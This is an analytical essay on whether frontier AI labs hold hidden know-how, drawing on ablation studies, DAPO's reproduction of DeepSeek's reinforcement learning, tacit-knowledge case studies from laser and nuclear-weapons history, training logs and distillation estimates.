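Olmo's mid-training results suggest that data accounts for much of a recipe's value. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that most algorithmic progress comes from data, on the grounds that architectures and training methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024. The essay proposed ablations to test this claim.

An experiment from September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, did something close to this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the most efficient model size for each compute budget, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the newer data was worth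 a factor of 12.0 and the newer model recipes a factor of 3.7.

They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The improvements look less independent when measured in compute. The newest recipe and data together gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying their separate factors gives 44 (12.0 × 3.7). Effects that add in test points don't necessarily multiply in compute. Some of the discrepancy may come from measuring the factors at different scores, but it resembles the interactions that Gundlach and colleagues found.

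The ratio between data and design probably doesn't carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully selected text. Many design improvements save no compute in small runs but keep large ones from failing. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the results were noisy enough that the 2022 recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget.

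The experiment also leaves out the data that closed developers may value most. Its datasets are mostly different selections from the same web crawl and include no text written by hired experts. The experiment covers only pre-training and does not study machine-generated text. A factor of 12 for public data therefore doesn't include what private data might add or set an upper limit on it. It does suggest that the data fully open developers release is valuable.

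### Gains that grow with compute

All these small experiments find much less progress than historical statistics do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 test results to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain between an LSTM, the kind of network that preceded the Transformer, and a modern Transformer. Adding other studies' estimates for data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs raised this to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

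Their explanation is that a few innovations become more valuable as compute increases. When they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives an advantage of 352-fold.

The second such innovation was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that most additional compute go into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the correction saves, and it gives these factors:

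| Training compute (FLOP) | Value of the correction |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7 |

A team with 10²⁰ FLOP would have gained 20% from knowing the better rule and might not have noticed the difference. A team with a thousand times as much would have wasted most of its compute without it. (The formula assumes that developers followed the older rule exactly, which many may not have done.)

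The two innovations and smaller improvements worth a factor of 2.6 give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, with the two innovations accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The historical estimate is still 6.5 times higher. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the total depends heavily on the fitted slopes. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, put the total at 6,930. The same comment points out that loss on ordinary text may miss the benefit of better data for practical tasks. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, since the Transformer's advantage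 also grew within the measured range.

If it is right, some of what looks like secret know-how at the frontier is public know-how used at a larger scale. When two developers follow the same published recipe, the one with more compute will gain more over older methods. Only a comparison at the same compute keeps this effect out of the know-how ratio K.

Small developers may also fail to find improvements that appear only in large models. Ettinger and colleagues developed Olmo's recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one. Averaging the weights of two mid-training runs raised the larger model's mathematics score by about 3 points over the better run, but early trials on the smaller model had shown no similar gain. Researchers are still testing how well small runs predict the results of larger ones, even for choosing data. *DataDecide* (2025)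 tests this by comparing 25 text collections on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### Can public components limit the value of hidden ones?

Ablations of public components can show how much a single idea tends to help, but they can't set an upper limit on what closed developers know, because researchers can't remove a component they don't know about. Most of the ideas that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by less than a factor of 1.5. If such factors multiplied perfectly, a tenfold advantage would require 13 secret ideas that each gave a factor of 1.2, or 6 that each gave 1.5, and interactions between the ideas would raise both numbers.

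A company that runs thousands of experiments could still plausibly have a tenfold advantage made up of many small secrets. The public record may also be a biased sample, since companies have more reason to publish ideas they lose little by sharing.

Ablations of public recipes can badly underestimate hidden know-how, and are most likely to do so just after a closed developer has made a discovery. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step from ordinary to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would. In the summer of 2024, when the method was still secret, no ablation of a published recipe would have revealed that such a large component was missing. Within a few months, DeepSeek had found a way to train reasoning models, and by the end of 2025 reasoning training was part of Olmo's public recipe.

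Training a public recipe at much higher compute would give a better limit. *Project Greenhouse* mentions an open project that in October 2026 was training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. If the developers publish the whole recipe, outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's methods at similar compute, although OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of gpt-oss-120b.

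## Can outsiders reproduce a recipe from what is published?

In the best-documented case, outsiders who followed a published recipe reached about two thirds of the reported score. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason. A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the same algorithm to a model that DeepSeek had also used. Their version scored 30% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's. The team then raised the score to 50% by adding its own techniques, which it published eight weeks after DeepSeek's report.

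A rerun like this tests how complete a recipe is. If a competent team follows the paper and falls short, then

reported score − reproduced score = effect of omitted details + effect of the team's own errors and choices

Only the first term measures missing knowledge, in this case what an open-weight developer left out of a fairly detailed paper. Outsiders can't rerun a closed developer's method if it hasn't been published.

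### Rerunning DeepSeek's reinforcement learning

R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most teams to train. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a smaller experiment that applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. The trained model solved 47% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the ByteDance and Tsinghua team also started from Qwen2.5-32B.

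DeepSeek's algorithm is called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward r by comparing it with the known solution. The algorithm then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and 4 answers out of 16 are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

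Yu and colleagues' plain version of GRPO reached 30%. They then added five changes, one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + Token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + Dynamic sampling (the full DAPO system) | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's run | 47 | |

Overlong filtering excludes answers from training if they hit the length limit before they are finished. Plain GRPO penalizes these answers even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, which gives the model a misleading signal.

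Clip-Higher loosens a safeguard in GRPO, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, usually by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% has no effective upper limit, because its ceiling would be 108%. As common tokens become more likely, rare ones can't catch up, and the model soon writes nearly identical answers to some questions. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%.

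Soft overlong punishment penalizes very long answers gradually. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full size of −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point of reward. The token-level loss weights all tokens equally, whereas plain GRPO averages within each answer first, which gives a token in a 10,000-token answer a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. The token-level loss raised the score by only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it made training more stable.

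Dynamic sampling made the largest difference. It discards questions whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps generating answers to other questions until the batch is full. The model learns nothing from the discarded questions because every advantage is zero, and such questions become more common as the model improves.

The individual gains are less certain than the total. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five gains are smaller than that. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. They also tested the changes in only one order, and components of a recipe often interact, so the size of each gain may depend on that order.

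The shortfall is also hard to express as a compute-efficiency factor. Yu and colleagues write that plain GRPO could reach only 30% from this base model. If that is right, no amount of extra training would have brought it to 47%, and the factor is infinite. Their full system passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but not necessarily with half the compute, because dynamic sampling generates answers that it then discards.

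### Did the paper leave out what mattered?

Yu and colleagues suspected that "critical training details may have been omitted" from DeepSeek's report and cited other groups that had struggled to reproduce its results. Later disclosures make it possible to at least partly check this suspicion.

In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the report. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a section on training details. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical points, including the kinds of data it had used. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that the company had "basically showed its hand". DeepSeek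 also revised its original report in January 2026, and the new version gives settings for the Qwen experiment that can be set beside those of the DAPO team:

| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO team |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | mathematics, code and science | mathematics only (17,000) |
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
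| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Penalty for moving away from a reference model | small, with a new reference every 400 steps | none |

At least two of the DAPO team's problems seem to result from missing settings, one of which is the length limit. DeepSeek allowed answers to be 60% longer, so presumably fewer of them were cut off. With the same limit, the DAPO team might have had less need for its two length corrections.

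The other is the clipping limit, which DeepSeek called a "hyper-parameter" in its first report without giving a value. The revised report gives a value of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, compared with the usual 0.2. At 10, a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 11% in a single round, instead of 1.2%. DeepSeek explains that a low value stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one risks instability. It does not list the value for the Qwen experiment, but if it used anything similar, Yu and colleagues had identified the right problem but made a much smaller correction.

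The reference model is a similar case. GRPO normally penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. The DAPO team dropped the penalty, reasoning that a reasoning model has to change a great deal. DeepSeek kept the penalty but regularly replaced the copy, which also lets the model move far from its starting point.

Other differences were the DAPO team's own choices. DeepSeek's first report already said that the Qwen experiment used code and science questions as well as mathematics. DeepSeek lists no equivalent of dynamic sampling, the most valuable addition, among its settings for that experiment, so it was probably an improvement to the recipe rather than a missing part of it. The 17 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much the omissions lowered the score in this case. Running plain GRPO with DeepSeek's disclosed settings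 would give a better estimate.

A single unreported setting can make a method look worse than it is. The revised report compares GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, on a mathematics test. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, the default in most public software, but nearly as well when that setting was 1.0. Someone who read only that DeepSeek had used PPO, and who left the setting at its default, would have concluded that the method didn't work.

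The revised report also explains how DeepSeek built its training questions, which may be harder to reconstruct than the algorithm. For code, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The official test cases are not public, so it had an earlier model write programs that generate candidate tests. It then used correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect solutions. A reader can imitate this procedure but will not get the same questions.

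### Open-R1 and the help of a finished model

Hugging Face began its own reproduction within days of R1's release. A contributor to the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, on a site run by the Open Source Initiative, had pointed out that DeepSeek published neither adequate information about its data nor the code for processing it and training on it. Hugging Face's chief executive announced that his team would rebuild both and release them.

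Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team first checked that it could measure R1 correctly. According to its update after one week, the team ran DeepSeek's released models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and got the scores DeepSeek had reported. Any reproduction needs this check, because a faulty test set-up would otherwise look like an incomplete recipe. Test settings can also differ between teams. The DAPO team and DeepSeek, for example, used different degrees of randomness when sampling answers to AIME.

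The code repository for Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) reports that models trained on its dataset of R1's solutions to mathematics problems match the small models DeepSeek had made by distillation. The result confirms that DeepSeek's distillation method works as described, but it is little evidence of whether outsiders could have trained R1, because R1's weights were already available to produce the solutions, which was the hard part. By DeepSeek's figures, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after training to imitate R1, compared with 47% after reinforcement learning.

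### When the base model does the work

Both 32-billion-parameter runs started from the same model, whose training data Alibaba has not released. Sharing a starting model makes the comparison fair, but does not show whether either recipe would work on another model. An experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) gave good reason to doubt that either would.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Anyone who tested a new training method only on the Qwen model could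 therefore have credited the method with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues blame the clipping limit, which tends to strengthen whatever a model already does most. For Qwen, this is reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

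*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation: random rewards damage a strong model less because most of the answers they happen to reward are correct. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that this cannot fully explain. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both learned from exactly the same stored answers and random rewards, but the extra 0.13% of training data changed the outcome.

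The data in OLMo 2's mid-training is public, so researchers can look for what made the difference, but they can't do that with Qwen. This weakens the DAPO team's 50% score as evidence about public knowledge, because part of the result may depend on data that only Alibaba knows, possibly including the AIME 2024 problems. This doubt affects the 17-point shortfall less than the scores, since DeepSeek's run had the same advantage.

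Even a base model's score before reinforcement learning can be misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* finds that Qwen's base models do much worse when the question is wrapped in the official chat format, which they were not trained to use. Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from adapting to the format. Testing a recipe properly would require running it on several base models, at least one of them fully open, and using questions written after all of them were trained.

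### Which reproductions become public

The DAPO team reported its score of 30% as the starting point for a system that reached 50%. A team that had stopped at 30% would have had much less to publish, and its attempt would probably have stayed unknown. Published reproductions therefore make missing details look easier to recover than they are, which makes the knowledge gap look smaller than it is. ByteDance is also an unusually capable outsider, with its own language models and plenty of chips.

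There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the old one they compare it with, and a weak baseline makes the improvement look larger. Yu and colleagues call their baseline "naive". If they had spent as long on it as on their additions, the shortfall might have been smaller.

Releasing everything makes such doubts easier to settle. The DAPO team published its code and its 17,000 training questions, so others can rerun the system itself instead of rebuilding it from a description. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) trains on the same questions, uses DAPO as one of its baselines, and makes its own change in fewer than 30 lines of code. It also tests on AIME 2025 and 2026, which are newer than the competition the DAPO team tested on.

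Even a successful reproduction at 32 billion parameters can't establish that a published recipe is complete for the largest models. The DAPO system is that size and was trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek's largest run used a model about twenty times as large and raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples. DeepSeek says that run took 198 hours on 512 processors, or about $202,000 at rental prices, which many companies could afford. But that figure excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American, and the smaller experiments that gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up.

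## What do developers know that a written recipe leaves out?

Developers know how to recognize a training run that is going wrong, which small experiments to trust and which ideas have already failed. A finished recipe contains little of this knowledge, some of which nobody could write down. Studies of laser builders and weapons designers suggest that lacking such knowledge can delay competent people for months or years. This kind of knowledge clearly exists in model training too, but there are only rough guesses about how much compute it is worth.

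The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* explains that we focus on the whole object and are aware of its parts only as clues. An engineer who senses trouble from a glance at a training curve may be doing the same.

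### Building a laser from a paper

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories by studying how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the five North American ones from which the technique had spread.

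Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visits, phone calls or staff exchanges, and often needed more than one round. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Two attempts failed because the adviser, though he had all the details, had never built the laser himself.

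The experts often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some scientists were also secretive, telling Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. His finding therefore covers everything the papers lacked, including what scientists deliberately held back. He also warns that a new experimental technique probably suits his argument unusually well.

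*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported values up to eight times as high as any Western laboratory could reach. Physicists from Glasgow and Moscow began working in each other's laboratories in 1998, and in June 1999 the Glasgow team obtained a value in the Russian range. One of its members then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes at least some of the 20-year delay to tacit knowledge but does not estimate how much.

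### Copying a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on designers' tacit knowledge, and that the world could lose the ability if designers stopped training successors. MacKenzie gives the history behind this claim in *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. By 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory, which he directed, had a technical staff of about 3,000.

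The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American design from a detailed diagram and description supplied by the physicist Klaus Fuchs. It took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The written recipe may still have saved time, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. A shortage of material can hide the value of know-how here, just as a shortage of chips can in AI.

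American nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace their judgment about which results to trust. They said a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. MacKenzie admits that some of this testimony came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, who had an interest in making their skills seem irreplaceable. He also reports that later nuclear states all seem to have succeeded with their first test, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have slowed these programs without stopping them.

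### What changes when the apparatus is software

A training recipe is easier to copy than a laser because most of the apparatus is software. Spinardi and MacKenzie themselves classify computer files as explicit knowledge, in a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists through personal contact, and a full release of code, data and logs would convey most of them:

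| Kind of knowledge | Why the written account lacks it | Would a full release convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert withholds it, or the journal has no space | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't think to ask | Yes, for an exact rerun |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point at it or demonstrate it | Mostly |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without noticing | Yes, for an exact rerun |
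| Uncognized | People have the ability but don't know how they exercise it, as with speaking grammatically | No |

The fourth row shows the largest difference from the laser. If a model works only because of a default setting that nobody has thought about, the code still contains that setting, whereas a physicist copying a laser could miss a detail like that. Logs also let an outsider compare a rerun with the original step by step and find where they diverge.

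However, following a recipe exactly only reproduces a model that already exists. A developer who wants a larger model or has different chips must change the recipe and decide which parts still apply. Small training runs are cheap enough to repeat many times, so people can learn a lot by trial and error. Even the richest companies can afford only a few of the largest runs, which leaves much less room for trial and error at that scale.

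### What training records contain

Three unusually detailed records show the kinds of decisions developers make during training. The first concerns OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, for which Meta also released a day-by-day logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. The loss also diverged several times, meaning the model suddenly got worse at predicting text.

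To recover, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Deciding how far back to go was difficult. They learned to choose a point where a scaling factor that protects small numbers from rounding errors was still at least 1, and after which the signals in the network's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. A list of final settings would leave out the failed attempt and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Another team would need that rule if its run diverged at a different point.

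Meta had automated much of this work by the time it trained Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, on a cluster of some 16,000 graphics processors. Only three problems needed significant manual intervention. If each interruption had stopped training for an hour, the cluster would have lost 32% of its time, compared with 5% if each had lasted ten minutes. The shorter interruptions would have left 1.4 times as much compute for training, with the same model architecture, data and settings.

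Some faults on this cluster were harder to notice because the chip still worked but ran slowly, which can hold up thousands of others. Meta's engineers built tools that produced a short list of possible causes, and investigated those by hand. Someone still had to judge when a slowdown was bad enough to look into.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, contains the clearest example of a misleading experiment. After about a trillion tokens, the model scored worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although its loss looked normal. The team was slow to suspect tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several processors, because their preliminary experiments had used it too and had given plausible results.

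The team trained a smaller model with and without the splitting, and the split version did worse because processors sharing a layer had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The team corrected the error and restarted from the beginning, discarding a trillion tokens of training. Anyone who downloads the corrected code gets the fix without needing to know about the problem. Someone who writes new code from a description of the recipe could make the same mistake, and would also have to decide whether a disappointing score justified discarding weeks of work.

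The same account gives a rare figure for the compute used to learn what works. Experiments, debugging and the abandoned start took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A team that already knew the results could therefore have saved at most 37% of the total. Hugging Face was able to write down most of what it learned, so that knowledge is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. But developers rarely publish their failures, so other teams use compute repeating them.

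### What departing staff take with them

If people hold important knowledge, it should move with them when they change employers. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), an interview with the podcast hosts Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang, Wang says that California's ban on non-compete agreements lets researchers take what they have learned to a rival, though not their employer's intellectual property. Asked what a government would gain by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading OpenAI's emails for months, he says it would still lack hard-won expertise in running very large clusters, some of which may be specific to OpenAI's set-up.

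Fanelli infers that the founders of the French company Mistral brought unique knowledge with them, because some had co-written Meta's first LLaMA paper and their model was better than LLaMA for its number of parameters. But he also takes Anthropic as a sign that people fall behind soon after they leave a company, because its founders came from OpenAI and Claude had reached only the level of GPT-3.5.

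Neither example separates the effect of people from the effect of compute. A model can be better for its size because its developer trained it on more text, which requires more compute but not necessarily any special knowledge. Claude 2 had probably used far less compute than GPT-4. Anthropic overtook GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, months before the interview appeared, so the Anthropic example would now support the opposite conclusion.

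Hiring and compute also influence each other. Fanelli observes that companies with many chips can attract the best researchers, and well-known researchers presumably find it easier to raise money for chips. A company that improves after hiring has often bought more compute in the same months. Even with compute held constant, staff moves would measure tacit knowledge and trade secrets together, since a new employee brings both. An expert may also be less productive after moving because, as Fanelli points out, a researcher with a good idea needs colleagues who can run the hardware and the rest of the training system.

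### The case of Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is the best evidence that hidden knowledge matters little. Meta chose conservative methods and described them in a long report. It used a standard Transformer instead of a mixture-of-experts design, and fairly simple post-training instead of more complicated reinforcement learning. The model still nearly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an estimated 1.4 times the compute. If closed developers had known how to cut compute needs tenfold, an openly documented model should not have come so close with so little extra compute.

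This is a strong argument against a large secret advantage in mid-2024, at least for ordinary language models. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview less than two months later. The argument is weaker against tacit knowledge, because Meta already had experience from training OPT-175B and two generations of Llama. Showing that the report is sufficient would require a team without that experience to train an equally good model from it.

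Conservative methods also reduce the need for skill, but they use more compute. Meta used such methods for Llama 3.1 405B, and Alibaba soon matched that model with a fifth of the compute, possibly helped by other models' outputs. When Meta adopted a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4, the Scout version performed poorly for its compute. Meta's experience with the earlier method may not have carried over to the new one, but other things could also have gone wrong.

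Llama 3.1 also shows that tacit knowledge need not favor closed developers. Skills that Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI all have cancel out of the know-how ratio K, however long they took to acquire. But a university or start-up that has only the published papers may be unable to compete without those skills. Tacit knowledge therefore probably explains more of the gap between closed developers and newcomers than of the gap between closed and leading open-weight developers.

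### Can tacit knowledge be sized?

Researchers have shown that tacit knowledge exists but have not yet measured its total value. The nearest thing to an estimate is Ben Cottier's guess that an inexperienced team would need four times as much compute to replicate GPT-3, but this covers only part of what such a team lacks. Hugging Face's records imply that a team that could skip the experiments would save at most a factor of 1.6, but this excludes everything the developers had learned from earlier models. The shortfall in the DAPO team's first rerun of DeepSeek's method reflects both missing settings and the team's own choices.

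A proper measurement would need two equally experienced teams with the same chips, documents and code, but only one team could talk to the original developers. If both trained until they reached the same score, the ratio of the compute they used, including failed runs, would measure the value of that contact. The experiment would need several pairs of teams, because one lucky or unlucky run could easily outweigh the effect. No published study appears to have tried this with language models. It would be affordable for a model the size of SmolLM3, but the result might reveal little about the largest runs, where mistakes cost the most and few people have any experience.

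## How far does training on closed models' outputs distort the measurements?

Training on closed models' outputs, known as distillation, probably makes the knowledge gap look smaller than it is, perhaps by a factor of two to five in compute. The evidence for that range is thin because nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the effect. Some researchers who build open models think distillation matters much less today than American companies and government agencies claim.

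### Capability without the recipe

Suppose a closed developer has spent a year learning how to train a model to repair software, which took practice environments, a way to score attempts and many failed runs. A second developer can send the finished model 100,000 bug reports, collect the repairs and train its own model to predict them token by token. The student model picks up much of the teacher's skill, but the second developer still doesn't know which environments, scoring rules or settings produced it. The second developer would have to find these out to go beyond the teacher.

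In its original, narrower sense, distillation means training a student model to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens. APIs don't reveal that full distribution, so outsiders use the finished text instead. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Olmo 3 team writes that most of this use is fairly harmless. Developers have a strong model refine data they already own, generating many tokens to get a few good ones. They can also have it grade their own model's answers or write practice tasks.

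### The effect on each method

Distillation makes replication lag too short. A gain of D in effective compute is worth 10 × log₁₀(D) ECI points if a tenfold increase adds 10 points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gain can be converted into months:

| Gain from outputs (D) | ECI points | Months taken off the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
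| 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.6 |

If the measured lag is six to eight months and D is 3, open developers would have been 10 to 12 months behind without closed models' outputs, assuming they had nothing else to train on instead.

In comparisons at equal training compute, distillation makes open developers look more efficient than they are, because the compute counted for the student model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In Mertens and colleagues' main regression, OpenAI is 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba. If training on closed models' outputs had tripled Alibaba's measured efficiency and OpenAI had no comparable gain, the ratio due to know-how alone would be 4.5.

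The figures also usually omit the compute used to generate the text, which can be substantial. According to Interconnects, the Olmo 3 team used millions of processor-hours for synthetic data. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million processor-hours, though on different hardware.

The distortion is harder to see in ablations. Suppose researchers add a training stage that uses mathematics solutions written by a closed model, and the score rises by 15 points. They will credit the new stage with the whole gain, although part of it comes from their choice of problems and part from the closed model's ability. They could separate the two by training on a weaker model's solutions to the same problems. If the score then rose by only 5 points, the closed model's greater ability would account for the other 10. Reproductions are also distorted, because outsiders who can copy a finished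 model's answers, as Hugging Face did with R1, don't have to rediscover how to train it.

### How large is the gain?

The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho used the results in April 2026 to judge how much distillation can save. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
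|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but it keeps about a third on AIME and has learned little on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Ho finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He considers such a large difference suspicious and rightly looks for evidence from broader sets of tests.

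One of Ho's two rough examples is Olmo 3, which came close to Qwen 3 32B with a sixth of the training tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with other improvements, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. That holds only if the rest of the recipe was at least as efficient as Alibaba's recipe for Qwen 3, and if Qwen 3 didn't also learn from other models' outputs. If it did, the factor of six shows only how much more Olmo 3 gained from distillation than Qwen 3 did.

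The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem, from their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. The reduction here is in parameters, while Olmo's is in tokens, and it is hard to convert either into training compute.

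Ho weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Distillation also doesn't require much data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at roughly 5,000 tokens each, total about 4 billion tokens.

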